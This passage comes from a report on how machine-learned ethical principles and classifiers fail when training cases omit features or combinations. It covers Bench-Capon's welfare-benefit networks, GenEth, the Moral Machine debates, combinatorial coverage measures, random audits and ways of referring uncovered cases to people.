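- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 applicants, half of whom qualified. For each condition, the program made an equal number of the others fail it, then chose their remaining details at random, so most of them failed several conditions. Three networks trained on these applicants classified about 99% of new ones correctly. Yet all three ignored the distance condition, and two treated even very young applicants as old enough. Only the least accurate network gave age and sex any weight, and it set the pension age far too low.

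Bench-Capon explains how the networks could score so well. Suppose a network has learned only four of the conditions. Of 1,200 unqualified applicants, it correctly refuses the 800 designed to fail one of those four. If each of the other 400 has an even chance of meeting each of the four, only 1 in 16 will meet them all. The network therefore wrongly accepts 25 applicants in 2,400 cases, for an accuracy of 98.96%.

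He then tested the networks on qualified applicants and on unqualified applicants who each failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that had learned four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%, so the networks had not fully learned even those four.

When he retrained the networks on applicants of this kind, two of the three reached about 98% on the harder test and still scored about 99% on the original one. The third never got much above 80% during training. The successful networks still set the pension age 15 years too low for both sexes, but they had learned the five-year difference between men and women.

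Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. They added tests in which applicants met every condition except possibly the one being tested. The table gives the results with 50,000 training cases. The figures vary by a few percentage points between network designs.

| Unqualified applicants in the training set | Original kind of test | Single-failure test | Age and sex test | Distance test |
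|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at least one condition, usually several | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| Fail exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that approved everyone would score 42.5% on the age and sex test and 50% on the distance test. Networks trained on either of the two training sets score nearly the same on the original kind of test, although those trained on the first set had learned little about two of the six conditions.

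Changing the kind of case also helped more than adding cases. When Steging and colleagues used only 2,400 training cases, switching to cases that fail only one condition raised accuracy on the age and distance tests by roughly 30 percentage points. Using about twenty times as many cases of the original kind raised it by only 8 to 16 points.

Neural networks have no explicit clauses, but a program that learns rules made the same kind of error. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) trained CN2, a standard rule learner, on data like Bench-Capon's. It learned six rules for refusing applicants and reached 99% accuracy. Five of the rules were correct or very nearly so, but the sixth wrongly refused anyone over 89, and CN2 learned no rule about distance.

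CN2 also failed to learn that men have a higher pension age. Every man in the training data who was over 60 but below that age also failed another condition, so CN2 could classify them all correctly without considering sex. A 62-year-old man who met the other five conditions would receive the benefit by mistake. Možina and colleagues warn that systematic errors like this discriminate against particular groups.

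They improved the rules by repeatedly finding the case the program misclassified most often and having an expert explain the correct decision. Seven explanations raised accuracy to 99.8% and produced both distance rules, but not the rule about men's pension age, because no misclassified case depended on it. Correcting a learner's visible mistakes does not help with a situation missing from both the training and test cases.

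Sometimes the isolating case is present but rare. Steging and colleagues also used a part of Dutch law that determines when someone must pay for damage. Its ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible cases, and in 16 of them the only reason not to pay is that the act cannot be attributed to the person. A training set of 500 cases, half of them requiring payment, would contain about four such cases on average. Networks trained on sets of that size reached around 96% accuracy or better across the 1,024 cases. But when the only reason not to pay was that the act could not be attributed to the person, the most complex network still predicted a duty to pay about 87.5% of the time.

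Ethicists' cases can combine reasons in the same way, as MedEthEx's chemotherapy case does with harm and lost benefit. The remedy is to separate the reasons, as Bench-Capon did by letting applicants fail one condition at a time. He concluded that a network is more likely to learn a condition correctly when more of its training cases lie near the boundary. He also recognised that someone must already have some idea of the conditions to construct such cases.

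That knowledge can be useful even when the data are poor. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023) used court cases generated from experts' description of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Specially constructed training sets made the models more accurate and helped them learn the underlying rules better.

### Answers that people could not give

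A case may describe a situation well but leave out the answer that most people would choose. Visitors to the Moral Machine website, for example, could not say that the self-driving car should ignore a difference between the two groups, such as age or gender.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this omission by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half the participants had to favour one group over another, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among participants who had to favour one gender, 87.7% spared women. Among those who could also opt for equal treatment, 97.9% did so.

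A learner trained on the forced choices would therefore learn a rule favouring women that almost everyone in the other group rejected. More forced choices would only make the rule look better supported.

The Moral Machine's researchers disputed the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), pointing out that the first two options mention killing and the equal option does not. They suggest that the equal option could just as accurately say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had asked 843 people about a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

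Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who were obeying the law. So the wording affected the answers, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from visitors who had finished their 13 cases and agreed to explain their decisions. These visitors could move a slider for each feature, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint. For age, most people still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

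Social status was the only feature for which the slider answers clearly differed from the original choices. In the cases, people tended to save those of higher status, but with the sliders they chose equality. Both research teams found that forced choices produced a preference about status that people rejected when given the option.

The evidence about age is less clear. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, which may have discouraged people from moving it far. Bigman and Gray asked about general policy, but someone can support equality as a policy and still favour a child in a particular accident. The number of people who used the sliders does not determine which answer a car should follow.

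The same problem can arise in a principle learner, because the ethicist must mark one action in each case as better. If she has no moral reason to prefer either action, the learner still treats her choice as a real preference. GenEth also infers its duties from these choices, so if gender were on the list, choosing to save a woman only to break a tie could lead it to infer a duty to favour women.

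A case can also omit a possible action. In GenEth's driving dilemma, a car that could sound a warning might prevent the collision without overriding the driver, but a warning isn't one of the two listed actions, so it can't be chosen. The learned principle could rank a warning if someone added it with its own duty values, so a missing action is easier to repair than a missing feature.

### Why queries cannot find a missing feature

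Bigman and Gray point out that a self-driving car can treat people equally by ignoring or failing to detect their age and gender. In that case, leaving those features out is the right decision. Leaving out a feature creates a blind spot only if the feature should affect the verdict.

Halving cannot discover such a feature. Suppose φ(x) is the list of feature values that the learner uses to describe situation *x*. Every candidate rule takes only this list as its input, so for two situations *x* and *x′*,

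if φ(x) = φ(x′), then h(x) = h(x′) for every candidate rule *h*.

Once someone has judged *x*, all the remaining candidates predict the same verdict on *x′*. Asking about *x′* therefore has an expected information gain of zero, even if *x* and *x′* differ in a way that should reverse the verdict.

In MedEthEx's virus case, the ethicists said to accept the refusal. If the patient looked after small children alone, and easing his symptoms would let him care for them, an ethicist might well say to try again. But if the duties cover only the patient's own interests, both versions have the same three differentials. A learner that has an answer for the first version will therefore rate the second as not worth asking about.

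Asking more questions or adding more complicated rules based on the same features would not help. The children cannot affect the output of any candidate rule, so they never cause the candidates' outputs to differ.

Someone might still happen to judge both versions. If the verdicts differ, a learner that requires a perfect fit will have no candidate rules left, and GenEth would ask how the cases differ. A learner that allows for occasional errors could treat one of the answers as a mistake. Tolerating inconsistent answers protects the rule against careless ones, but it can also hide a missing feature.

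The underlying assumption, which Keswani and colleagues call *complete information*, is that the learner has access to everything the person explicitly uses to decide. They note that this assumption is common in active learning because it makes questions easier to generate.

Some systems in robotics research have the same limit. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) describes several earlier systems that learn what people want by asking them to compare two behaviours. These systems could learn only weighted sums of features their designers had already chosen.

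Queries work much better when a feature is on the list but people have taught it badly. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee but pays little attention to how close the arm comes to a person. The robot estimates from the demonstrations which features the teacher conveyed well. It keeps what it learned about those features, discards what it learned about the rest, and asks people to compare movements that differ in the features it still needs to learn.

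In simulations, this method scored an average of 13% higher than standard active learning after five questions, measured by how well the robot's chosen movements suited the person. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the method also worked better than standard questioning, and telling participants which feature to focus on improved the results further.

But Merker and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. The robot can find out that its teacher neglected the distance to a person only because that distance is on the list. The method also uses a language model to judge which listed features are irrelevant, and the robot starts by assuming that those features matter little. If one of them does matter, the robot may ask few questions that could correct the mistake.

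Telling people to focus on one feature had another drawback. In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, the robot's performance improved at first and then declined as it asked more questions, because the answers taught it about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. GenEth's lane-keeping clause has a similar defect, since the training cases support keeping to the lane but include none where doing so conflicts with preventing harm.

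### Which gaps each method leaves

An ethicist who writes whole stories can include a feature that nobody has listed. But realistic stories often combine several reasons for the same action, as the chemotherapy and hay-bale cases do. Using only cases that ethicists agree on also excludes many close conflicts.

Contrasting cases separate reasons that vary together, if the feature in question can vary alone. But they show that feature's effect only for the combinations of other features that someone tests. A designer who varied each feature of the clear-lane case separately could still miss the conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm, because the conflict appears only when both of those features change.

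A generator that produces every combination of the listed features can include all ten of GenEth's pairs. Random generation is less reliable, because cases that isolate one reason may be rare. If six conditions each fail half the time, only 1 applicant in 64 will fail a particular condition and no other. Bench-Capon's first training set had this weakness, even though a program had generated 2,400 applicants. With either kind of generator, anything missing from the template will also be missing from every case.

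Queries work well for finding missing cases in which listed duties conflict. Some rules that fit GenEth's six cases have a condition on harm in the lane-keeping clause, and others don't. These rules give different verdicts on the driver who swerves around the cyclist, so a learner that looked for such differences could find that case and ask about it. It could not find the patient's children this way; someone would have to mention them, either in a story or when explaining a verdict.

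## Checking whether a case set is complete enough

Nobody can prove that a case set includes every relevant feature, but a designer can look for gaps in several ways before anyone relies on the learned principle. The easiest is to count the combinations of feature values that occur in the cases, which requires no new judgments.

### Counting combinations

Software testers use this check when a program has too many combinations of settings to test them all. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, define a measure of *combinatorial coverage*: the share of all possible combinations of *t* values that occur in at least one test. If there are *k* features with *v* possible values each, the number of combinations is

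C(k, t) × vᵗ,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* features from *k*. Five duties with five levels each give 10 × 25 = 250 pairs of values and 10 × 125 = 1,250 triples.

A single case contains ten of the 250 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 cases. Twenty-five are enough if the designer numbers the levels from 0 to 4, uses every combination of levels *x* and *y* for the first two duties, and gives the other three duties the remainders of x + y, x + 2y and x + 3y after division by 5. Judging every combination of levels across all five duties would take 3,125 cases.

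Starting from one case and changing one feature at a time covers much less. Kuhn and colleagues show that when each feature has v levels, this method covers (1 + t(v − 1))/vᵗ of the combinations of t features. At five levels, that is 36% of pairs and about 10% of triples. With five features, the method uses 21 cases to cover 90 pairs, whereas 25 well-arranged cases cover all 250. However, Kuhn and colleagues also cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which tests that changed one setting at a time found as many faults as tests covering every pair.

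Counting pairs or triples is worthwhile only if few failures depend on larger combinations, and *TestifAI* (2026) explicitly assumes that few do. GenEth's driving rule partly meets this condition because each of its six contradictions appears when just two duties conflict.

Counting the pairs of values that the cases cover would have revealed most of the gaps behind those contradictions. Suppose the designer records only whether one action is better than, equal to or worse than the other on each duty. The five duties then have 90 possible pairs of values, and the published cases and their reverses cover 50 of them (56%), by this report's calculation. Ten of the 40 missing pairs are direct conflicts between duties, including the one between keeping to the lane and preventing harm. Another 12 have no difference in autonomy, which is impossible if taking control always reduces the driver's autonomy.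 Kuhn and colleagues exclude impossible combinations from the count, and doing so here raises the coverage to 50 of 78, or 64%.

The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. In the treatment dilemma, three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal form 21 pairs. The next table compares three sets of cases. It uses the verdicts of MedEthEx's published rule and counts a verdict as settled if dominance determines it.

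| Case set | Cases | Pairs covered, of 21 | Verdicts settled, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx's training cases | 4 | 10 (48%) | 16 |
| The four cases that fix the whole grid | 4 | 11 (52%) | 18 |
| A set that covers every pair | 9 | 21 (100%) | 13 |

The nine cases in the last row include each combination of harm and benefit once. The refusal is fully autonomous when (harm, benefit) is (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0) or (2, 1), and less than fully autonomous in the other five cases. This set has perfect pair coverage but omits all four cases that dominance cannot settle from the others. A designer who trusts dominance should therefore check directly which verdicts dominance leaves open. Counting combinations is more useful when she doubts dominance or wants to find conflicts that nobody has considered.

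The percentage also depends on how she divides a situation into features. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, notes that treating the type and strength of a change as one factor gives different guarantees from treating them as two. In ethics, a single scale for harm might combine severity, duration and the number of people affected. A case set could then include every level of harm but no small harm to many people. Continuous features, such as speed, also need dividing into levels first, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes.

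A coverage count includes only the features someone has listed, so a set could cover all 1,250 triples of five duties without containing one patient with small children. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, warn that leaving out important features, or including unimportant ones, can make coverage misleading. To find out which listed features matter, they describe training a model many times, leaving out a different combination each time, and checking whether it performs worse on the missing combination. For a model that recognised aircraft in satellite images, the hour of the day affected performance but the maximum camera angle did not.

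Lanus and Freeman also report evidence that missing combinations cause errors in learned models. On a modified set of handwritten digits, accuracy was lower for test images with combinations that the training set lacked. In another experiment, researchers adapted a model to a new setting. Adding a few images that filled such gaps made the model more accurate than adding the same number of random images did.

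One example of each combination may not be enough, though. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a statistical model learns from repetition, so a combination that appears once may have little influence on it. By contrast, a single negative example can force a principle learner to add a condition if the learner must fit every judgment exactly. But such a learner also needs repetition if the people answering are inconsistent. In their pilot study, Lanus and colleagues also found that adding more data did not always correct the effects of an uneven distribution of combinations.

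### GenEth's Ethical Turing Test

Coverage measures the inputs, so it can't show whether the principle's verdicts are right. Anderson and Anderson tested the verdicts with an "Ethical Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal for comparing a machine's answers with a person's. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about GenEth's four types of dilemma. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) agreed with GenEth's principles.

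This figure overstates how well the principles handle new cases. About 60% of the questions (17 of 28) were training cases, which the principles fit by design. One of the five ethicists was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual scores between 75% and 89%. Only 44 of the 140 answers came from outside ethicists judging new cases.

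The new driving questions were also unlikely to expose the rule's contradictions. One was about a driver slightly above the speed limit, and the other about a lone driver who starts to brake for a hay bale. Neither resembles the case of the driver who leaves the lane to avoid a cyclist.

Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more pointedly would improve the result, but this might raise agreement for the wrong reason. If an ethicist disagrees because of something in the story that is not on the list of duties, the list is missing a feature, and a question that directs her to the listed duties would hide the gap.

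A better test would use only new cases, written by people who have not seen the principle. The cases would cover conflicts between every pair of listed duties. Ethicists from outside the project would read the full stories and answer before seeing the program's verdict, with the option to say "undecided" or propose another action. The researchers would count the principle as failing if it ranked each of two actions above the other. They would also report how often the ethicists agreed with one another, since 85% agreement with the program is a good result if ethicists agree with each other 85% of the time, but a poor one if they almost always agree.

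### What a random audit can rule out

To find out how often a principle will be wrong in use, the designer needs a random sample of the situations the system will be used in, with a person's verdict on each. Test questions that someone has designed cannot give this error rate.

If a kind of case makes up a fraction *q* of those situations, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no examples of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, a sample of 100 will contain none about 37% of the time.

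If the auditor finds no errors in *n* cases, the highest error rate *e* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, found by solving (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Audited cases, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a kind that makes up 1% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24% | 90% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

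GenEth's test had 11 new questions, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every one. Even if the questions had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with an error rate of 24%. The second row shows that an audit can also miss errors about a small group. If patients with small children made up 1% of the total, a principle that was wrong about all of them would pass a 60-case audit more than half the time.

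Random checks quickly become impractical as errors get rarer. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) gives the example of a filter for hate speech, which appears on fewer than one web page in 1,000. If the filter classifies 95% of each kind of page correctly, a reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page it missed. She would also find about 1,000 harmless pages it wrongly flagged.

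These calculations assume that the audited cases resemble the ones the system will face. An audit in one hospital may give little information about another with different patients. In an example from Lanus and Freeman, a model trained to classify images of planes from Southern California performed worse on images from Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not perform worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern set's feature pairs than the southern images covered of the northern set's. Comparing coverage can therefore give some warning before a system is used in a new place.

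Unlike a count of combinations, a random audit can reveal a missing feature, but only if the auditor sees the whole situation. If she sees only the duty levels, as the learner does, she can't tell that a patient has children.

### Comparing a simple rule with a better predictor

With millions of judgments, researchers can use a more powerful model to find where a simple rule fails. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did this with 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, each choosing which of two groups of pedestrians a car should spare. Their simple model gave each type of person or animal a value and added up the values on each side. It also applied a penalty to a side if saving it required the car to swerve, and another if that side's pedestrians were crossing illegally.

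Many of the largest differences between such a model's predictions and people's answers are noise, so they are an unreliable guide to improving the model. In the dilemma with the largest difference, 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans. A researcher who trusted the odd result might have invented a rule to explain it.

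*Scientific regret minimization* instead compares the simple model with a neural network trained on the same answers. Let *f* be the true pattern of choices, *y* the recorded answers, which include noise with variance σ², and *g* the simple model's predictions. The expected squared difference between the model and the answers is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

Only the first term on the right represents real mistakes by the model. If the researcher compares *g* with the network's predictions *f̂* instead, σ² gives way to

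E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²].

This quantity shrinks as the network becomes more accurate. Once it falls below σ², the network is a better guide to the simple model's mistakes than the answers are.

The simple model differed most from the network in dilemmas where the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would let the car kill the person. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The simple model's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans over animals, and in later rounds added principles about age and other features.

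After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, matching the network's. The average gain was small, but it came partly from correcting large errors in particular kinds of dilemma. New experiments supported several of the discoveries. For example, people chose to save criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save other humans over dogs.

That result describes what people chose and does not show that a machine should value criminals less. Someone has to decide which of the patterns found belong in an ethical principle.

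The method also found only new combinations of recorded facts. The neural network's 42 inputs described the people and animals on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. It could reveal that the simple model underestimated the difference between humans and animals, but not that people cared about something the website had never shown them. In the treatment dilemma, a network given only the three duty differentials would be as unable as the principle to take small children into account. A network given the full stories might predict the ethicist's verdicts better than the principle in cases involving small children, and so reveal the missing feature.

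Few ethical projects have enough judgments to train such a network, and Agrawal and colleagues' network did worse than the simple model when samples were small. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, avoid this problem by using Centaur, a model already trained on many psychological experiments. They also automate the search for patterns in the mispredicted cases, which researchers usually do by hand. Their program gives these cases to a language model, which rewrites the simple model, and then repeats the process.

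Binz and colleagues tested this on choices between two imaginary products, each rated by four experts of different reliability. After five rounds, the best rewritten model predicted people's choices slightly better than Centaur, by a measure that penalises complexity. Several of the rewritten models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. This is promising for learning principles from few judgments, but choosing a product is very different from choosing between duties, and Centaur predicts ordinary people's behaviour rather than ethicists' considered verdicts.

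### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers to find web pages that a filter would misclassify, and trusted reviewers checked the results. Workers received up to 50 cents for each error, with the largest payments for errors where the filter had been most confident.

They compared this with a standard method, in which reviewers check pages sampled evenly across the filter's levels of confidence.

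| Filter | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

The errors the workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the filter had classified an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the ordinary samples were close calls. Attenberg and colleagues argue that active learning also misses high-confidence errors, because it selects cases where the model is uncertain.

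The details of the payments affected what workers submitted. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because these were easier to find than the hateful pages it had missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the filter was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then created a separate task for each kind of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions quickly.

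*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* first derives readable rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then shows workers a rule and challenges them to find a case that contradicts it. The task can be simpler for a learned principle, which is already a readable rule. Given the principle that a car should take control whenever this is at least one degree better for lane-keeping, a reader can look for a situation where keeping to the lane would be a disaster. Readers can also describe cases with features that aren't listed, such as a patient having small children.

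A principle has no confidence score, so the designer needs another basis for the payments. She could pay most for errors that all the candidate rules share, since the learner would never ask about those cases itself. Judging the submissions takes more care than in the web experiment, where Attenberg and colleagues assumed that no one would dispute the right classification. A worker who disagrees with the principle may simply hold a different moral view, so several ethicists should judge each submission without knowing the principle's verdict. The designer cannot estimate the principle's error rate in use from the share of successful submissions, because the workers are looking for failures.

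Programs can now do part of this search. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates questions that expose errors in language models and groups the errors into clusters. Models with higher error rates tended to have more clusters (correlation 0.86). Clustering would also help when testing a principle, because a hundred wrong verdicts may all result from one missing condition. But people would still need to judge the difficult ethical cases a program generates, for the same reasons that model-supplied verdicts are risky in training.

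### Referring uncovered cases to a person

Some gaps will remain after all these checks, so the system also needs a way to recognise them in use. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Science of Rejection*, argue that learning when to reject a model's prediction is central to machine learning. A principle learner can base that decision on the judged cases and the rule itself:

- If the rule ranks each action above the other, or ranks neither above the other, refer the case.
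- If dominance does not determine the verdict from the judged cases, refer the case.
- If the situation is very different from every judged case, refer the case.

The first test needs only the finished rule. It would catch the cyclist's case but miss the two cells that MedEthEx's training cases left open. The second test would refer both cells, but it would also refer over 80% of the possible combinations in GenEth's driving dilemma. A rule that refers so many cases needs more training before anyone uses it.

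The third test requires a measure of distance. The documentation for DataEval's *Coverage*, a data-checking tool, calls an image uncovered if the dataset has too few similar images. Its example is a dataset with plenty of images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches.

When dominance is available, distance between duty levels is a poor guide to which cases to refer to a person. In the treatment dilemma, the open case with some harm and no benefit is only one step from the chemotherapy case. A fully autonomous refusal with nothing else at stake is two steps from the nearest judged case, yet dominance settles it. Referring the more distant case would therefore waste a person's time and leave the uncertain one unreviewed. Distance between the full descriptions could be more useful, because a story that mentions small children may differ from every story in the training set even if its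 duty levels are familiar. But it would also flag many stories that are unusual in ways that do not matter.

Referral helps only if a person can respond in time, and a car approaching a cyclist cannot wait for an answer. Lanus and Freeman describe systems that either hand control to a human operator or return to a safe state when they detect trouble. As with contested cases, the designer has to choose the car's default in advance. The car can still record the situation for ethicists to judge later, so that the next version of the principle can cover it.

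None of the three tests is certain to flag the patient with small children, because the case's duty levels may exactly match those of a judged case. An adviser such as MedEthEx could make this oversight less likely by showing the worker which duties it used and prompting her to add anything else that matters about the patient. If she mentions the children, an ethicist can judge the case and the designers can add the missing duty.
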